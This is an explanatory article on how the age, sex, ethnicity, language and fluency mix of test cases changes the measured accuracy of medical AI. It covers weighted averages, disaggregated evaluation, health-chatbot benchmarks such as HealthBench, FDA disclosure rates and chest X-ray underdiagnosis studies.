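# Patient diversity in test cases for medical AI: how age, sex, ethnicity, language and fluency change measured accuracy

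## What a test case is, and how an average hides a group

Medical AI is software that diagnoses illness, estimates a patient's risk of it, or answers questions about it. Developers evaluate this software by running it on test cases. A test case is one patient record, image, written scenario or conversation, together with the answer used to score the system's output. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring method, so that anyone can compare systems on the same terms. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World* similarly defines a benchmark as one or more datasets combined with a metric.

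The patients in a test set may differ from the people who will later rely on the system. For example, the set may include fewer old people, or almost no one with limited English. If the system works better for some patients than for others, its measured accuracy depends partly on who was in the test.

### Three kinds of system and their test cases

Image classifiers assign a label to a picture, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a mole. Most AI products on the US Food and Drug Administration's list are for medical imaging: 1,039 of more than 1,300, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026).

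A test case for an image classifier is an image plus a label. The label is the reference answer, meaning the diagnosis, advice or rubric that scorers treat as correct. *BenchX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) assembled 85,355 abdominal CT scans, each labeled for whether it contains a pancreatic tumor, and ran 12 tumor-detection models on them. The models produce a map of which voxels (three-dimensional pixels) look like tumor. A scan counts as positive if the number of marked voxels exceeds a fixed threshold, and as a true positive if its label is also positive. Some of the hospitals' collections came with tumor outlines that experts had reviewed. For the rest, two separate models proposed an answer, and radiologists settled the scans on which the models disagreed.

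A risk predictor takes a patient's health record, including diagnoses, blood results and prescriptions, and estimates the chance that a particular event has happened or will happen to the patient. Each test case is a record plus the outcome. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) gives a hypothetical example in which a researcher builds a model to detect heart attacks from the records of a hospital's past patients, each labelled with whether and when the patient had one.

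Language models answer patients or clinicians in ordinary prose. The test case may be a vignette, which is a short written description of a patient, usually composed by a clinician, or a whole conversation. Scoring is harder than for a scan because two good answers seldom share their wording. *PhysAssistBench*, the benchmark in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), therefore uses a rubric. Each case has a clinical question, data from the patient's electronic record and a reference answer. A language model uses these to write three to six criteria, which must be concrete and which a scorer can mark yes or no. For example, "The answer correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" is acceptable (creatinine is a blood measure of kidney function), but a criterion that asks only for a mention of the creatinine value is too loose. At least one criterion must concern reasoning or a recommendation,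 and where safety is at stake, another checks that the answer doesn't give a particular piece of dangerous advice.

None of these formats requires anyone to record who the patient is. A scan with a tumor label is a complete test case even if nobody knows the patient's age. To compare subgroups, which are sets of patients who share an attribute such as being over 65, an evaluator needs that attribute recorded, and this is often extra work. Chen and colleagues used a language model to extract age, sex and race from radiology reports and hospital records. Where the sources gave no clear answer, they entered "Unknown" and left the patient out of the comparison for that attribute.

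### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

Suppose a test set holds 100 chest X-rays. According to the reference answers, 20 show an enlarged heart and 80 do not. A classifier flags 12 of the 20 and clears 76 of the 80.

- Accuracy is the share of all cases it gets right: 88 out of 100, or 88%.
- Sensitivity is the share of ill patients it correctly flags: 12 out of 20, or 60%.
- Specificity is the share of healthy patients it correctly clears: 76 out of 80, or 95%.

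A program that called every heart normal would still be 80% accurate on this set, but its sensitivity would be zero. A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor measure of missed illness, even before anyone divides the patients into groups.

Real figures can look much like the invented ones. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a deep-learning classifier to recognize enlarged hearts and tested it on 22,281 chest X-rays. Its accuracy was 87% and its specificity 94%, but its sensitivity was 47%, so it missed more than half of the enlarged hearts. Among Black patients, accuracy was lower, at 83%, but sensitivity was higher, at 60%, so the classifier caught a larger share of enlarged hearts in this group while also raising more false alarms. Accuracy alone cannot show whether it served Black patients worse,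 because that depends on whether missed cases or false alarms do more harm.

### The aggregate score is a weighted average

An aggregate score is one figure for all the test cases together. As long as every case belongs to exactly one group, the number of correct answers in the whole set is the number in group A plus the number in group B, and so on. Dividing by the total number of cases gives

aggregate accuracy = (A's share of cases × accuracy for A) + (B's share of cases × accuracy for B) + …

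Suppose a system is right for 90% of patients in group A and 70% in group B, and its developer tests it on 950 cases from group A and 50 from group B. The system gets 855 of the A cases and 35 of the B cases right, so the developer reports an accuracy of 89%. But if group B makes up 40% of the target population, the people on whom or by whom the system will be used, then out of every 1,000 people it is right for 540 from group A and 280 from group B, an accuracy of 82%.

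Nobody has miscounted, and the system is the same in both places. The seven missing points are the product of two differences:

(40% − 5%) × (90% − 70%) = 7 percentage points

The error is zero if either difference is zero. A test set with the wrong proportions therefore doesn't distort the average if the system works equally well for everyone, and neither does a large gap between groups if the proportions are right. An evaluator who sees only the average cannot tell whether either condition holds.

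A small group also has little effect on the total. With group B at 5% of the cases, the aggregate in this example would be 85.5% if the system failed every B patient and 90.5% if it failed none. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example with 90 data points from group A and 10 from group B, in which a system that is right about all of group A and wrong about all of group B has an accuracy of 90%. In the chest X-ray test, Black patients supplied 1,164 of the 22,281 images, or about 5%. If accuracy for them had been 63% instead of 83%, the overall figure would have dropped by about one point.

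Small weights matter most when somebody uses the score to choose between systems. Add a second model to the example, slightly worse for group A and much better for group B:

| | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Score on the test set (5% B) | Accuracy in the target population (40% B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 90% | 70% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| Second model | 89% | 85% | 88.8% | 87.4% |

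A hospital that chooses by test score will buy the first model, which does more than five points worse on its patients. The ranking of real systems can also depend on the mix of patients. Chen and colleagues compared 12 tumor detectors and found that MedNeXt was the most consistent, but no model was best for every group.

The same arithmetic works for sensitivity and specificity, except that each group is weighted by its share of the ill patients in the test set for sensitivity, and by its share of the healthy ones for specificity. A group can make up a fair part of the test set and still have almost no effect on overall sensitivity if few of its members in the set have the disease.

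Correcting the proportions would give the hospital an accurate overall score of 82% for the first model. But accuracy is 90% for group A and 70% for group B, and anyone deciding whether to trust the system with a B patient needs the 70% figure. Reporting the score separately for each subgroup is called disaggregated evaluation, a practice that Barocas and colleagues set out to make more careful. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a paper on leaderboards for language models, calls aggregate metrics "structurally incapable of ensuring fairness". That is right as a point about arithmetic, because infinitely many pairs of group scores produce the same average. People still use aggregates because, as Suresh and Guttag observe, one number makes it easy to pronounce one model better than another.

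### Evaluation bias and training bias

Suresh and Guttag identify seven sources of harm from machine-learning systems, which roughly follow the stages of building and using a system. One of them, evaluation bias, arises in testing when the benchmark data for a task do not represent the population the system is used on. They add that the choice of metric can make this bias worse, since an aggregate score can hide poor performance on one group. They also think an unrepresentative benchmark encourages a whole field to make systems that work for the patients in the benchmark, because developers build what scores well.

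People often confuse this with a fault in the training data, which Suresh and Guttag list separately as representation bias. The training sample contains too few of some group, and the system then performs poorly for them. In Suresh and Guttag's example, a researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She collects more records of women who had heart attacks, retrains the model, and sees it improve. Adding women to the test set would have improved her knowledge of the model's errors without changing its answers. She needed that knowledge too, and could notice the problem only because her test data included women with heart attacks and recorded their sex.

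A system can be well tested and still be unfair. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a test of DenseNet-161, an image-recognition network, on three public collections of chest X-rays. The model did better on men's images than on women's in all three, and better on patients aged 40 to 64 than on younger or older ones. The groups with weaker results also had fewer images in the training data, which suggests, but does not prove, that the shortage caused the gaps. The gaps are visible because the researchers recorded age and sex and scored each group separately.

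A system can also be fair but badly tested. Suppose a classifier is equally accurate for all patients, but its developer tests it only on men in their fifties. The score will happen to be correct for everybody, but the developer has no grounds for saying so, and a regulator relying on that test could not tell this classifier from one that fails half of all women.

The best-known case of both faults occurring together comes from outside medicine. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) reported tests from April and May 2017 of three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were 87.9% to 93.7% accurate overall but misclassified 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4% of the people in two existing benchmarks. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences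 of Machine Learning*, an earlier draft of their taxonomy, Suresh and Guttag (2019) judge that training data probably caused the errors while the benchmarks failed to reveal them.

### Wrong weights, too few cases, or none

The make-up of a test set can mislead in three ways, and each needs its own repair.

The weights may be wrong, meaning that the test includes plenty of cases from every group but in different proportions from the target population. This is the fault in the worked example, and it is the easiest to correct. Anyone who knows each group's score and its share of the population can multiply the two for each group and add the results, which gives 82% without collecting new cases. The calculation assumes that the B patients in the test are like the B patients outside it.

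A test set may contain too few patients from a group to reveal a gap. If it has ten patients from group B, one answer more or less moves that group's score by ten points, and a finding of "no significant difference" may only reflect the shortage of patients. Even in the large chest X-ray test, the margin of error on sensitivity was about 2 points for the whole set and 6 for Black patients. Groups that combine several attributes, such as women over 65 with limited English, are smaller still. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) describes the usual procedure as splitting the data and computing each group's score separately. It proposes a statistical method that gives more reliable estimates, even for groups with fewer than 25 cases. Without such a method, the test set needs more patients from these groups.

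The test set may also contain no cases that would reveal the gap. Barocas and colleagues give an example from face identification, where a program must detect a face in a picture before it can identify the person. An evaluator who uses only pictures in which the detector has already succeeded will not learn that it fails more often for some people. Medical records can also leave out the relevant cases. Suresh and Guttag point out that data on an infectious disease may exist only for people who seemed ill enough to be sent for further screening. A risk predictor could be equally accurate for the rich and poor patients in those records and still fail poor patients who never reached a clinic. Reweighting the results cannot correct for this, because the missing patients have no scores to reweight.

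A test set can't show how accurate a program is for a group of patients if it includes nobody from that group, or if it doesn't record who belongs to it. Buolamwini and Gebru made this point about programs that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Researchers had reported that the programs were as accurate as experts, but without a record of each patient's skin type, nobody could pick out any dark-skinned patients and count the errors in their cases.

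## Comparing the test cases with the people who will use the system

To judge whether an aggregate score will hold for a new population, an evaluator needs to know each group's share of the test cases and its share of the people who will use the system. Few benchmarks report the makeup of their test cases, and the makeup of the users can't be worked out until someone specifies who they are and what they will use the system for.

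### Stating the use and counting against it

"A medical chatbot for the public" describes the users too vaguely to compare them with the test cases. A more useful description is "a chatbot on the website of a Texas clinic network, which tells patients, or parents asking about a child, how soon they need to see someone". The network records its patients' ages and insurance, knows how many ask for an interpreter, and can run a pilot to see what people type. Deborah Raji, who studies AI auditing at the University of California, Berkeley, recommends a similar approach in Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?* She suggests interviewing the people who do the work, collecting messages from pilot use, and asking hospitals how they use these systems. Raji complains that evaluators fall back on medical exams because exams are easy to download and run.

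A register leaves out people who never got an appointment, and a pilot log leaves out those who gave up after the first bad answer, so it is safer to use both and look at where they differ.

The evaluator also has to decide whose attributes to count. When a mother writes about her son's fever, his age is medically relevant, but the message reflects her language and fluency. A test case therefore needs separate fields for the patient and the writer.

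The comparison itself is a table. The figures here are invented, for a clinic network with a test set of 500 cases:

| Group | Share of expected users | Test cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient under 18 | 15% | 75 (15%) | None in number |
| Patient 65 or over | 30% | 20 (4%) | Too few |
| Writes in Spanish | 20% | 0 | No cases |
| Writes in English with difficulty | 10% | Not recorded | Unknown |
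| Patient has no health insurance | 18% | Not recorded | Unknown |

Reweighting can correct the overall average for the shortage of older patients, but 20 cases are too few to give a useful separate score for that group. The network has to collect or write Spanish-language cases. Before adding cases to cover fluency and insurance, it has to label the cases it has, and it may find that it already has enough.

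The children's row would look just as good if all 75 cases were ear infections, so a second table should compare the illnesses, the urgency and the kind of request. A third could cover important combinations, such as Spanish speakers over 65.

### Choosing the attributes

An attribute is worth recording if it could change the right answer or the system's chance of giving it. Each extra attribute takes time to label and divides the test cases into smaller groups, so the choice of attributes should depend on how the system will be used.

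**Age.** It's best to record exact ages and group them into bands later, since wide bands can hide differences. The chest X-ray network in the previous section did better on patients aged 40 to 64 than on younger or older ones, and a single band from 18 to 64 would have partly hidden that. A band from birth to 17 has the same problem, because a fever means something different in a newborn than in a teenager.

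**Sex and gender.** Sex affects anatomy, the possibility of pregnancy and the normal range of some blood tests, while gender affects how people describe their symptoms and how clinicians respond to them. The two need separate fields. For example, a transgender man who has a cervix still needs cervical screening, but a record that says only "male" will not show this. Published studies often report neither sex nor gender. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* covers AI papers on eye disease published in highly cited journals from 2020 to 2023. Only 58.6% reported sex or gender, and 35.8% reported race, ethnicity or ancestry.

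**Ethnicity and skin tone.** People who identify as the same ethnicity can have very different skin tones, so a test of a program that reads photographs of moles needs to record skin tone as well as self-reported ethnicity. For a chatbot that receives only text, ethnicity is the more useful field, because it can be associated with differences in disease rates and access to care. The choice of ethnic categories also matters. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, sorted the disclosures they found into White, Black, Asian and Other. "Asian" covers more than half of humanity, and "Other" can't be matched to any target population.

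**Language and fluency.** The label "English" covers both a retired English teacher and someone who arrived in the country last month and is still learning the language. If the network is worried about people like the second, the language field will not identify them, so somebody has to rate the writing or ask the writers how fluent they are. Use of plain vocabulary is separate from fluency, since a fluent speaker may know no medical terms.

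**Location.** A patient's country determines which drugs are on sale, what the law allows, what care costs and which infections are likely. Within a country, advice to go to the emergency department is harder to follow for someone who lives three hours from one.

**Income or insurance.** Insurance is more practical to record in the United States, because clinics already have it on file and it affects what care a patient can get. Where everyone has public coverage, income or neighborhood poverty is more informative. Evaluators seldom record any of these. Almarie and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI devices in which fewer than 1% of the filings included socioeconomic information.

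### When an attribute is missing

A blank in the age column can mean several things. The hospital may know the patient's age but not have copied it into the test set, in which case someone should add it. The person who wrote the message may have left it out. Such omissions are realistic, so the test set should keep them and label the age "not stated". Or the question may not be about a particular person ("what causes kidney stones?"), in which case the right label is "not applicable".

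If an unstated attribute, such as the patient's age, would change the right answer, the evaluator can keep two versions of the case. When the age is missing, the scorer checks whether the system asks for it or gives advice that is safe at any age. When the age is included, the scorer checks whether the answer takes it into account.

The evaluator should not treat a blank as the most common value or drop it without saying so. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that audits medical benchmarks and runs current models on them, shows how much missing data can affect a reported share. Its first release uses five benchmarks with 1,034 tasks. The team could work out a geographic setting for only 338 of them, of which 318 (94%) were in the United States. The share across all tasks could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the other 696 is American, to 98%, if all of them are, and an honest table would give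 that range.

A language model can often guess a patient's missing attribute from context. These guesses belong in a separate column from stated facts, and somebody should check a sample of the guesses.

### What six consumer benchmarks contain

In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, all Apple employees, profiled 18,707 queries from six public benchmarks of consumer health questions. They started with 20,034 queries and excluded 1,327 that seemed to come from health professionals.

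The profile has 16 fields in three groups. Context fields include the patient's age group, the language, the region, the amount of detail and whether the query contains test results. Topic fields give the body part, the medical specialty and any condition on a priority list. Intent fields describe what the person wants, such as an explanation or help deciding whether to see a doctor, and how risky the situation is. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, filled in the fields from written definitions. For two benchmarks built on Fitbit data, the researchers used simple rules instead, because the cases follow a fixed format.

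| Benchmark | Kind of query | Consumer queries | Aged 65 or over | Under 18 | In English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthSearchQA | Web search | 3,173 | 2 (0.1%) | 67 (2.1%) | 100% |
| MashQA (test part) | Web search | 3,490 | 13 (0.4%) | 180 (5.2%) | 100% |
| MedRedQA (test part) | Online forum post | 5,081 | 117 (2.3%) | 570 (11.2%) | 100% |
| HealthBench | Simulated conversation | 3,692 | 70 (1.9%) | 373 (10.1%) | 81.5% |
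| Fitbit sleep | Wearable data | 1,521 | 429 (28.2%) | 0 | 100% |
| Fitbit fitness | Wearable data | 1,750 | 230 (13.1%) | 0 | 100% |
| All six | | 18,707 | 861 (4.6%) | 1,190 (6.4%) | 96.4% |

All 682 non-English queries are in HealthBench. Malaria appears in 39 queries (0.21%) and tuberculosis in 25 (0.13%), although the two diseases kill more than 1.8 million people a year, mostly in poorer countries. Rajkomar and colleagues also found few queries about managing long-term illness (5.5%) or prevention (2.7%). Laboratory results appear in 5.2%. Suicidal thoughts appear in 73 queries, but 62 of those are forum posts, so the benchmarks that resemble chatbot conversations contain very few.

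The labels seem reliable, within limits. A second model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, tagged the HealthBench queries from the same instructions and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 98.6% of age groups and 99.8% of languages. Two physicians reviewed 80 queries, all in English, and found about 97% of the tags reasonable, but they judged only the tags for risk, intent and topic. The age and language figures therefore rest on agreement between two models that followed the same instructions, and a flaw in those instructions would affect both. The Fitbit data was labelled with simple rules, which marked all 1,750 fitness queries as mentioning obesity, and the researchers had to discard that field.

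### Is an unstated age a "standard adult"?

Rajkomar and colleagues describe the other 89% of queries as assuming a "standard adult", and conclude that current benchmarks mainly test safety for working-age adults in rich, English-speaking regions. But in their table they label the same 16,656 queries "Adult (age unspecified)", which could include older people. Someone who asks whether ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets, for example, may well be 75. Some of the queries do concern people of known working age, such as the Fitbit users between 18 and 64. Many others don't concern a patient. In both web-search benchmarks, more than nine queries in ten are about a topic in general, and the median HealthSearchQA query is seven words long.

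The 4.6% figure is therefore only a minimum for the share of questions in the set that come from older people. It is a better guide to the share that can test whether a chatbot changes its advice on learning that the patient is 82, since only queries that give an age can test this.

If anything, 4.6% is too high for that purpose. The two Fitbit benchmarks supply 659 of the 861 older-adult queries, but the researchers had expanded each sleep case into three queries and each fitness case into five. Those 659 queries therefore represent only 189 older people, all in cases about sleep or exercise. In the other four benchmarks, older adults account for 202 of 15,436 queries, or 1.3%.

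The geographic conclusion is less secure because it rests on the language count and on how rarely malaria and tuberculosis come up. The malaria figure is also hard to interpret without a target population, because one query in 500 may be enough for a chatbot used in Ohio but is too few to be useful for one used in Uganda.

Visits to doctors' offices are also an imperfect guide to who uses chatbots. Rajkomar and colleagues compare the benchmarks with such visits in the United States, where people aged 65 and over make 550 visits per 100 people a year, against 173 for those aged 18 to 44. Long-term illness is the main reason for 39% of visits. They also cite a poll in which about a third of US adults reported using AI for health information, with more use among younger adults, uninsured people and ethnic minorities. A developer of a consumer chatbot should therefore expect fewer older users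 and more uninsured ones than the visit figures suggest. The paper acknowledges that its outside figures are only approximate comparisons.

The paper argues that without test cases nobody can tell whether models do worse on the missing groups, though it doesn't claim that they do. It compares this to a drug trial, which has to report who took part even if there is no sign that the drug fails in anyone else. That is a fair position, but the paper overstates it by saying the benchmarks provide no evidence at all for these categories. MedRedQA has 570 queries about children and HealthBench has 373, and anyone who has a model's answers to them could already score them separately.

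As a remedy, Rajkomar and colleagues propose that every health benchmark come with a "query profile" covering clinical topics, intents, richness of context, clinical complexity, and the presence of data such as lab results or scans. They have released software that produces the profile for any dataset in a standard format, so a first count now takes little work. The profile includes age group and language under clinical complexity, but comparing patient groups would also require sex, ethnicity, income and fluency, which it leaves out.

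### HealthBench, and what "49 languages" refers to

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a common test for health chatbots and has a reputation for breadth. Physicians wrote a rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in all, and a language model does the scoring. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark and compares it with HealthBench, a model generated most of HealthBench's conversations. The patients are therefore largely invented, and their ages and languages reflect choices by the designers and the model.

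*TheraAgent* (2026) makes clear that the figures people quote for HealthBench (262 physicians, 60 countries and 49 languages) describe the physicians. Nigam Shah, a Stanford researcher, called the breadth "amazing" on the basis of these figures in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The figures don't show how many languages the conversations are in or how many conversations are in each language. *ClinConsensus* notes that HealthBench's distribution of conversation languages is unreported.

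The tags from Rajkomar and colleagues provide some of the missing information. Of the 3,692 consumer conversations, 3,010 are in English and 682 (18.5%) are in other languages. The other five benchmarks have far less variety in language. However, "non-English" is a single category, so a clinic that serves Spanish speakers still can't tell whether 300 of these conversations are in Spanish or only ten. The published profile of HealthBench also lists no countries, and we can't infer the patients' home countries from the physicians'.

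OpenAI has published HealthBench error rates for particular themes as well as an overall score. On conversations that call for adjusting to local health conditions, for instance, GPT-4o failed 13.7% of the time and GPT-5-thinking 0.0%. (Newer models have since replaced both.) These results are useful, but they are grouped by theme rather than by type of patient. The global health figure combines every country and language in that theme, and it doesn't show whether answers were worse for older people. Measuring that would require adding the age tags to the conversations and scoring the 70 older patients separately.

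Even when a benchmark includes a group's questions, its scoring can mark the right answers for that group as wrong, and counting patients won't reveal this. In *Beyond the Rubric* (2025), researchers used HealthBench to judge Myna Bolo, a chatbot that answers questions about sexual and reproductive health in India. Some answers lost marks for referring to Indian laws or prices because the criteria were based on American ones. The researchers thought local clinicians would have judged such answers safe and useful.

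### What device makers disclose

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary for each AI medical device it authorizes. Almarie and colleagues reviewed the summaries for all 168 machine-learning devices authorized in 2024. Companies disclosed the sex of test patients for 73 devices (43.5%), more often than any other attribute. Only 26 summaries (15.5%) gave race or ethnicity. Only 49 (29.2%) gave both sensitivity and specificity, so even with full patient details, most summaries would not have let a reader compare accuracy across groups.

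The 2024 figures are better than the earlier ones. The review of 692 devices that Almarie and colleagues use for comparison found race or ethnicity in 3.6% of filings up to 2023. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers almost the same devices, found demographic characteristics for 4.5%. None of these counts include the 331 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2025, which brought the total to 1,430 by December, according to *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*.

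RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, reported on a review of about 900 devices, just over half of which had a clinical performance study. Of those studies, 23.2% had information on age subgroups and 28.7% on sex subgroups. Even for dementia software, the public evidence gave patients' ages for fewer than half of the devices, according to *Demographic data supporting FDA authorization of AI devices for Alzheimer disease* (JAMA, 2025).

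A buyer may not even learn which ages a device is for. Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026) describes a study in which nearly 60% of the official statements of intended use didn't mention patient age, and only 4.4% of devices were labeled for use in children. Almarie and colleagues counted 17.9% of the 2024 devices as having a pediatric use. The two studies cover different years and may have counted devices for all ages differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the labels are hard to interpret.

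Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, point out that a company may submit data that the FDA reviews but the public summary omits. A blank in the summary therefore shows only that nothing was disclosed about these groups, not that nobody looked at them. A hospital still cannot compare the test patients with its own.

Researchers often record patients' demographics but omit the small further step of reporting performance for each group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* examined 545 validation studies of radiology products already on sale. Of these, 392 gave patient counts by at least one of age, sex or ethnicity. Only 77 of those also gave the product's performance for the same groups, and the other 315 published no matching scores.

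### When a missing group gets its own benchmark

One way to fill a gap in test cases is to build a test set for the affected group alone. *A Women's Health Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Gruber, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) does this for women. Over six weeks, 17 physicians, pharmacists, researchers and a nurse practitioner wrote 345 realistic questions on women's health, from the point of view of a patient, a clinician or someone checking the evidence. One of 13 language models, picked at random, answered each question. If the expert found an error in the answer, the question became a candidate for the benchmark, together with a short explanation and, where possible, a source for the correct answer.

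The experts submitted 143 such failures. Reviewers at Lumos AI, the company behind the project, removed duplicates, questions that weren't specific to women, and doubtful or harmless errors. That left 96 questions, including 41 on obstetrics and gynecology and 24 on emergency medicine. All 13 models then answered all 96 questions and failed about 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 had the lowest failure rate, at 47% (45 questions), and Ministral-8B had the highest, at 73%. The models had particular trouble recognizing when a woman needed urgent care. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced most of them.

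Because of how the 96 questions were selected, the 60% failure rate doesn't show that chatbots get most women's health questions wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of questions wrong. If an evaluator asks it 2,000 questions and keeps only the 100 it got wrong, the same chatbot will fail nearly every question on the resulting benchmark, even though its error rate in ordinary use is still 5%.

With 13 models the effect is weaker, because a question was included if any one of them failed it. But models tend to fail similar questions. The benchmark measures how often a model fails questions that some model has already failed, which is a poor guide to how often it fails overall. GPT-5's 45 failures amount to 13% of the original 345 questions, but it was not tested on all of the other 249. Its failure rate on the full set could be anywhere from 13%, if it would have answered all 249 correctly, to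 85%, if it would have got them all wrong.

The first round comes much closer to an ordinary error rate, because its questions were set before anyone knew which ones the models would fail. The models got 96 of 345 wrong, or 28%, though that figure depends on how many of the 47 discarded failures were real errors.

The scoring distorts the results in the other direction. In the second round, a single evaluator checked each answer only for the mistake that the expert had found in the first round. An answer that avoided that mistake but made a new, worse one counted as correct.

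The 96 questions are still useful as a list of known mistakes, and a developer can rerun them after each update to see which mistakes remain. The ranking of models may also be informative, although each model faced a few questions that were included because that same model had failed them. But the set has no comparable questions about men, so it can't show whether the models serve women worse than men. To test that, the experts would have had to write matching questions about men's health and keep every question, whether or not a model failed it.

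For children, by contrast, the evidence comes from part of a general benchmark. *InclusionMed* (November 2026) reports results by specialty on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 questions from clinicians. It covers its ten highest-ranked models, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The median score was 49.9 out of 100 for pediatrics and 58.2 for internal medicine, and all ten models did worse on pediatrics. Obstetrics and gynecology had the highest median of the six specialties, 60.6, which is a reason not to take the 60% failure rate at face value.

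This is better evidence of a gap than a benchmark of failures could provide, because the same models answered both sets of questions and were scored the same way. It doesn't prove that the models are worse with children, since the pediatric questions may be harder. It also concerns doctors' questions, and parents write differently and leave out different things. None of the five benchmarks in *InclusionMed*'s first release was designed mainly for patients and the public.

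## Testing on real patients' images and records, group by group

Many group-by-group tests of medical AI take their cases from hospital archives, where scans, photographs and records already have a diagnosis. These real cases include blurred images and second illnesses, which invented cases tend to leave out. But each hospital has its own patients and its own way of taking images, so when a system does worse for one group, the evaluator has to work out whether the patients, the images, the diseases or the hospital made the difference.

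### Drawing the cases

The simplest method is to test on a random sample of a hospital's past cases. Each group then appears in roughly its true proportion, so the overall score is a fair estimate for that hospital. The method works less well for rare groups, since a sample of 1,000 will contain only about 30 people from a group that makes up 3% of the patients.

Developers often draw this sample from the same pool as their training data. *Machine learning for medical imaging*, a review of the field's methods, warns against this because the test data should match the target population. A classifier can do well in such a test by learning the quirks of one hospital. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models that predicted pneumonia by identifying where the X-ray came from.

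An evaluator can instead take the same number of cases from every group, say 200, even if a group is rare. Every group then gets a usable score, but the overall average doesn't reflect the real patient population until someone reweights it. The same method works for diseases. For *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024), researchers assembled 2,500 skin cases from Stanford's electronic consultation system. They kept only 20% of the cases of eczema and related conditions to leave room for rarer ones, then adjusted the results so that each of those cases in effect counted five times.

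Choosing a fixed number of patients from each group also lets the evaluator match them. For each patient in one group, the evaluator looks for a patient in the other with the same diagnosis, sex and approximate age, so that those three things can't explain a gap in accuracy. However, the matched patients may be unusual for their own group.

Neither method gets around the fact that a single hospital's records carry that hospital's mix of patients. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, used five public collections of chest X-rays, and the patients in them differ a great deal:

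| Collection | Source | Images | Under 18 | Over 80 | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | 0% | 15% | 16% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 223,458 | under 0.1% | 16% | 5% |
| ChestX-ray14 | Bethesda, Maryland | 112,120 | 5% | 1% | Not recorded |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 160,736 | 3% | 23% | Not recorded |
| VinDr-CXR | Hanoi | 5,323 | 24% | 5% | Not recorded |

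Resampling cannot add children to the Boston images or produce a score for Black patients from the Spanish ones. Published work has also drawn on data from few places. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* cites a review of AI articles from 2015 to 2019 in which the imaging data came largely from California, Massachusetts and New York, and 34 US states supplied none.

Medical AI often scores lower when it is tested on patients at outside hospitals. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review, describes a 2019 skin-lesion contest in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (an average that gives each diagnosis equal weight) was 82.0% on familiar kinds of images and 58.8% on a more varied set. However, the equipment, diseases and labeling at a new hospital change along with the patients, so these tests are more useful for detecting a problem than for explaining it.

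### Missed disease in chest X-rays

*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) is the best-known study of chest X-rays by patient group. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues trained the image-recognition network DenseNet-121 on each of three collections described above (MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14) and on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. They split the patients at random into training, validation and test sets, trained each model five times and averaged the results. The X-rays date from 1992 to 2017, and researchers now use larger models for this task.

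The network could label an X-ray "no finding", meaning no sign of disease. The researchers measured how often it gave this label to patients who had a disease, and called this the underdiagnosis rate. They worried most about this error because a hospital might use such software to decide whose X-ray a doctor should look at first.

Their headline measure of overall performance was the AUC, or area under the curve. It is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The averages were near the best published results at the time:

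| Collection | Average AUC, all patients | Sex missed more often | Age group missed most often |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.834 | Female | 0–20 |
| CheXpert | 0.805 | Female | 20–40 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.835 | Male | Over 80 |
| All three | 0.859 | Female | 0–20 |

Only MIMIC-CXR had data on ethnicity and insurance. In that dataset, the network also missed disease more often in Black and Hispanic patients and in those with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women, and most often in patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

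An average AUC of 0.834 does not show these differences between groups, which can be large. When Yang and colleagues tested a newer model on the Boston images, its AUC for "no finding" was 0.85, but its underdiagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80.

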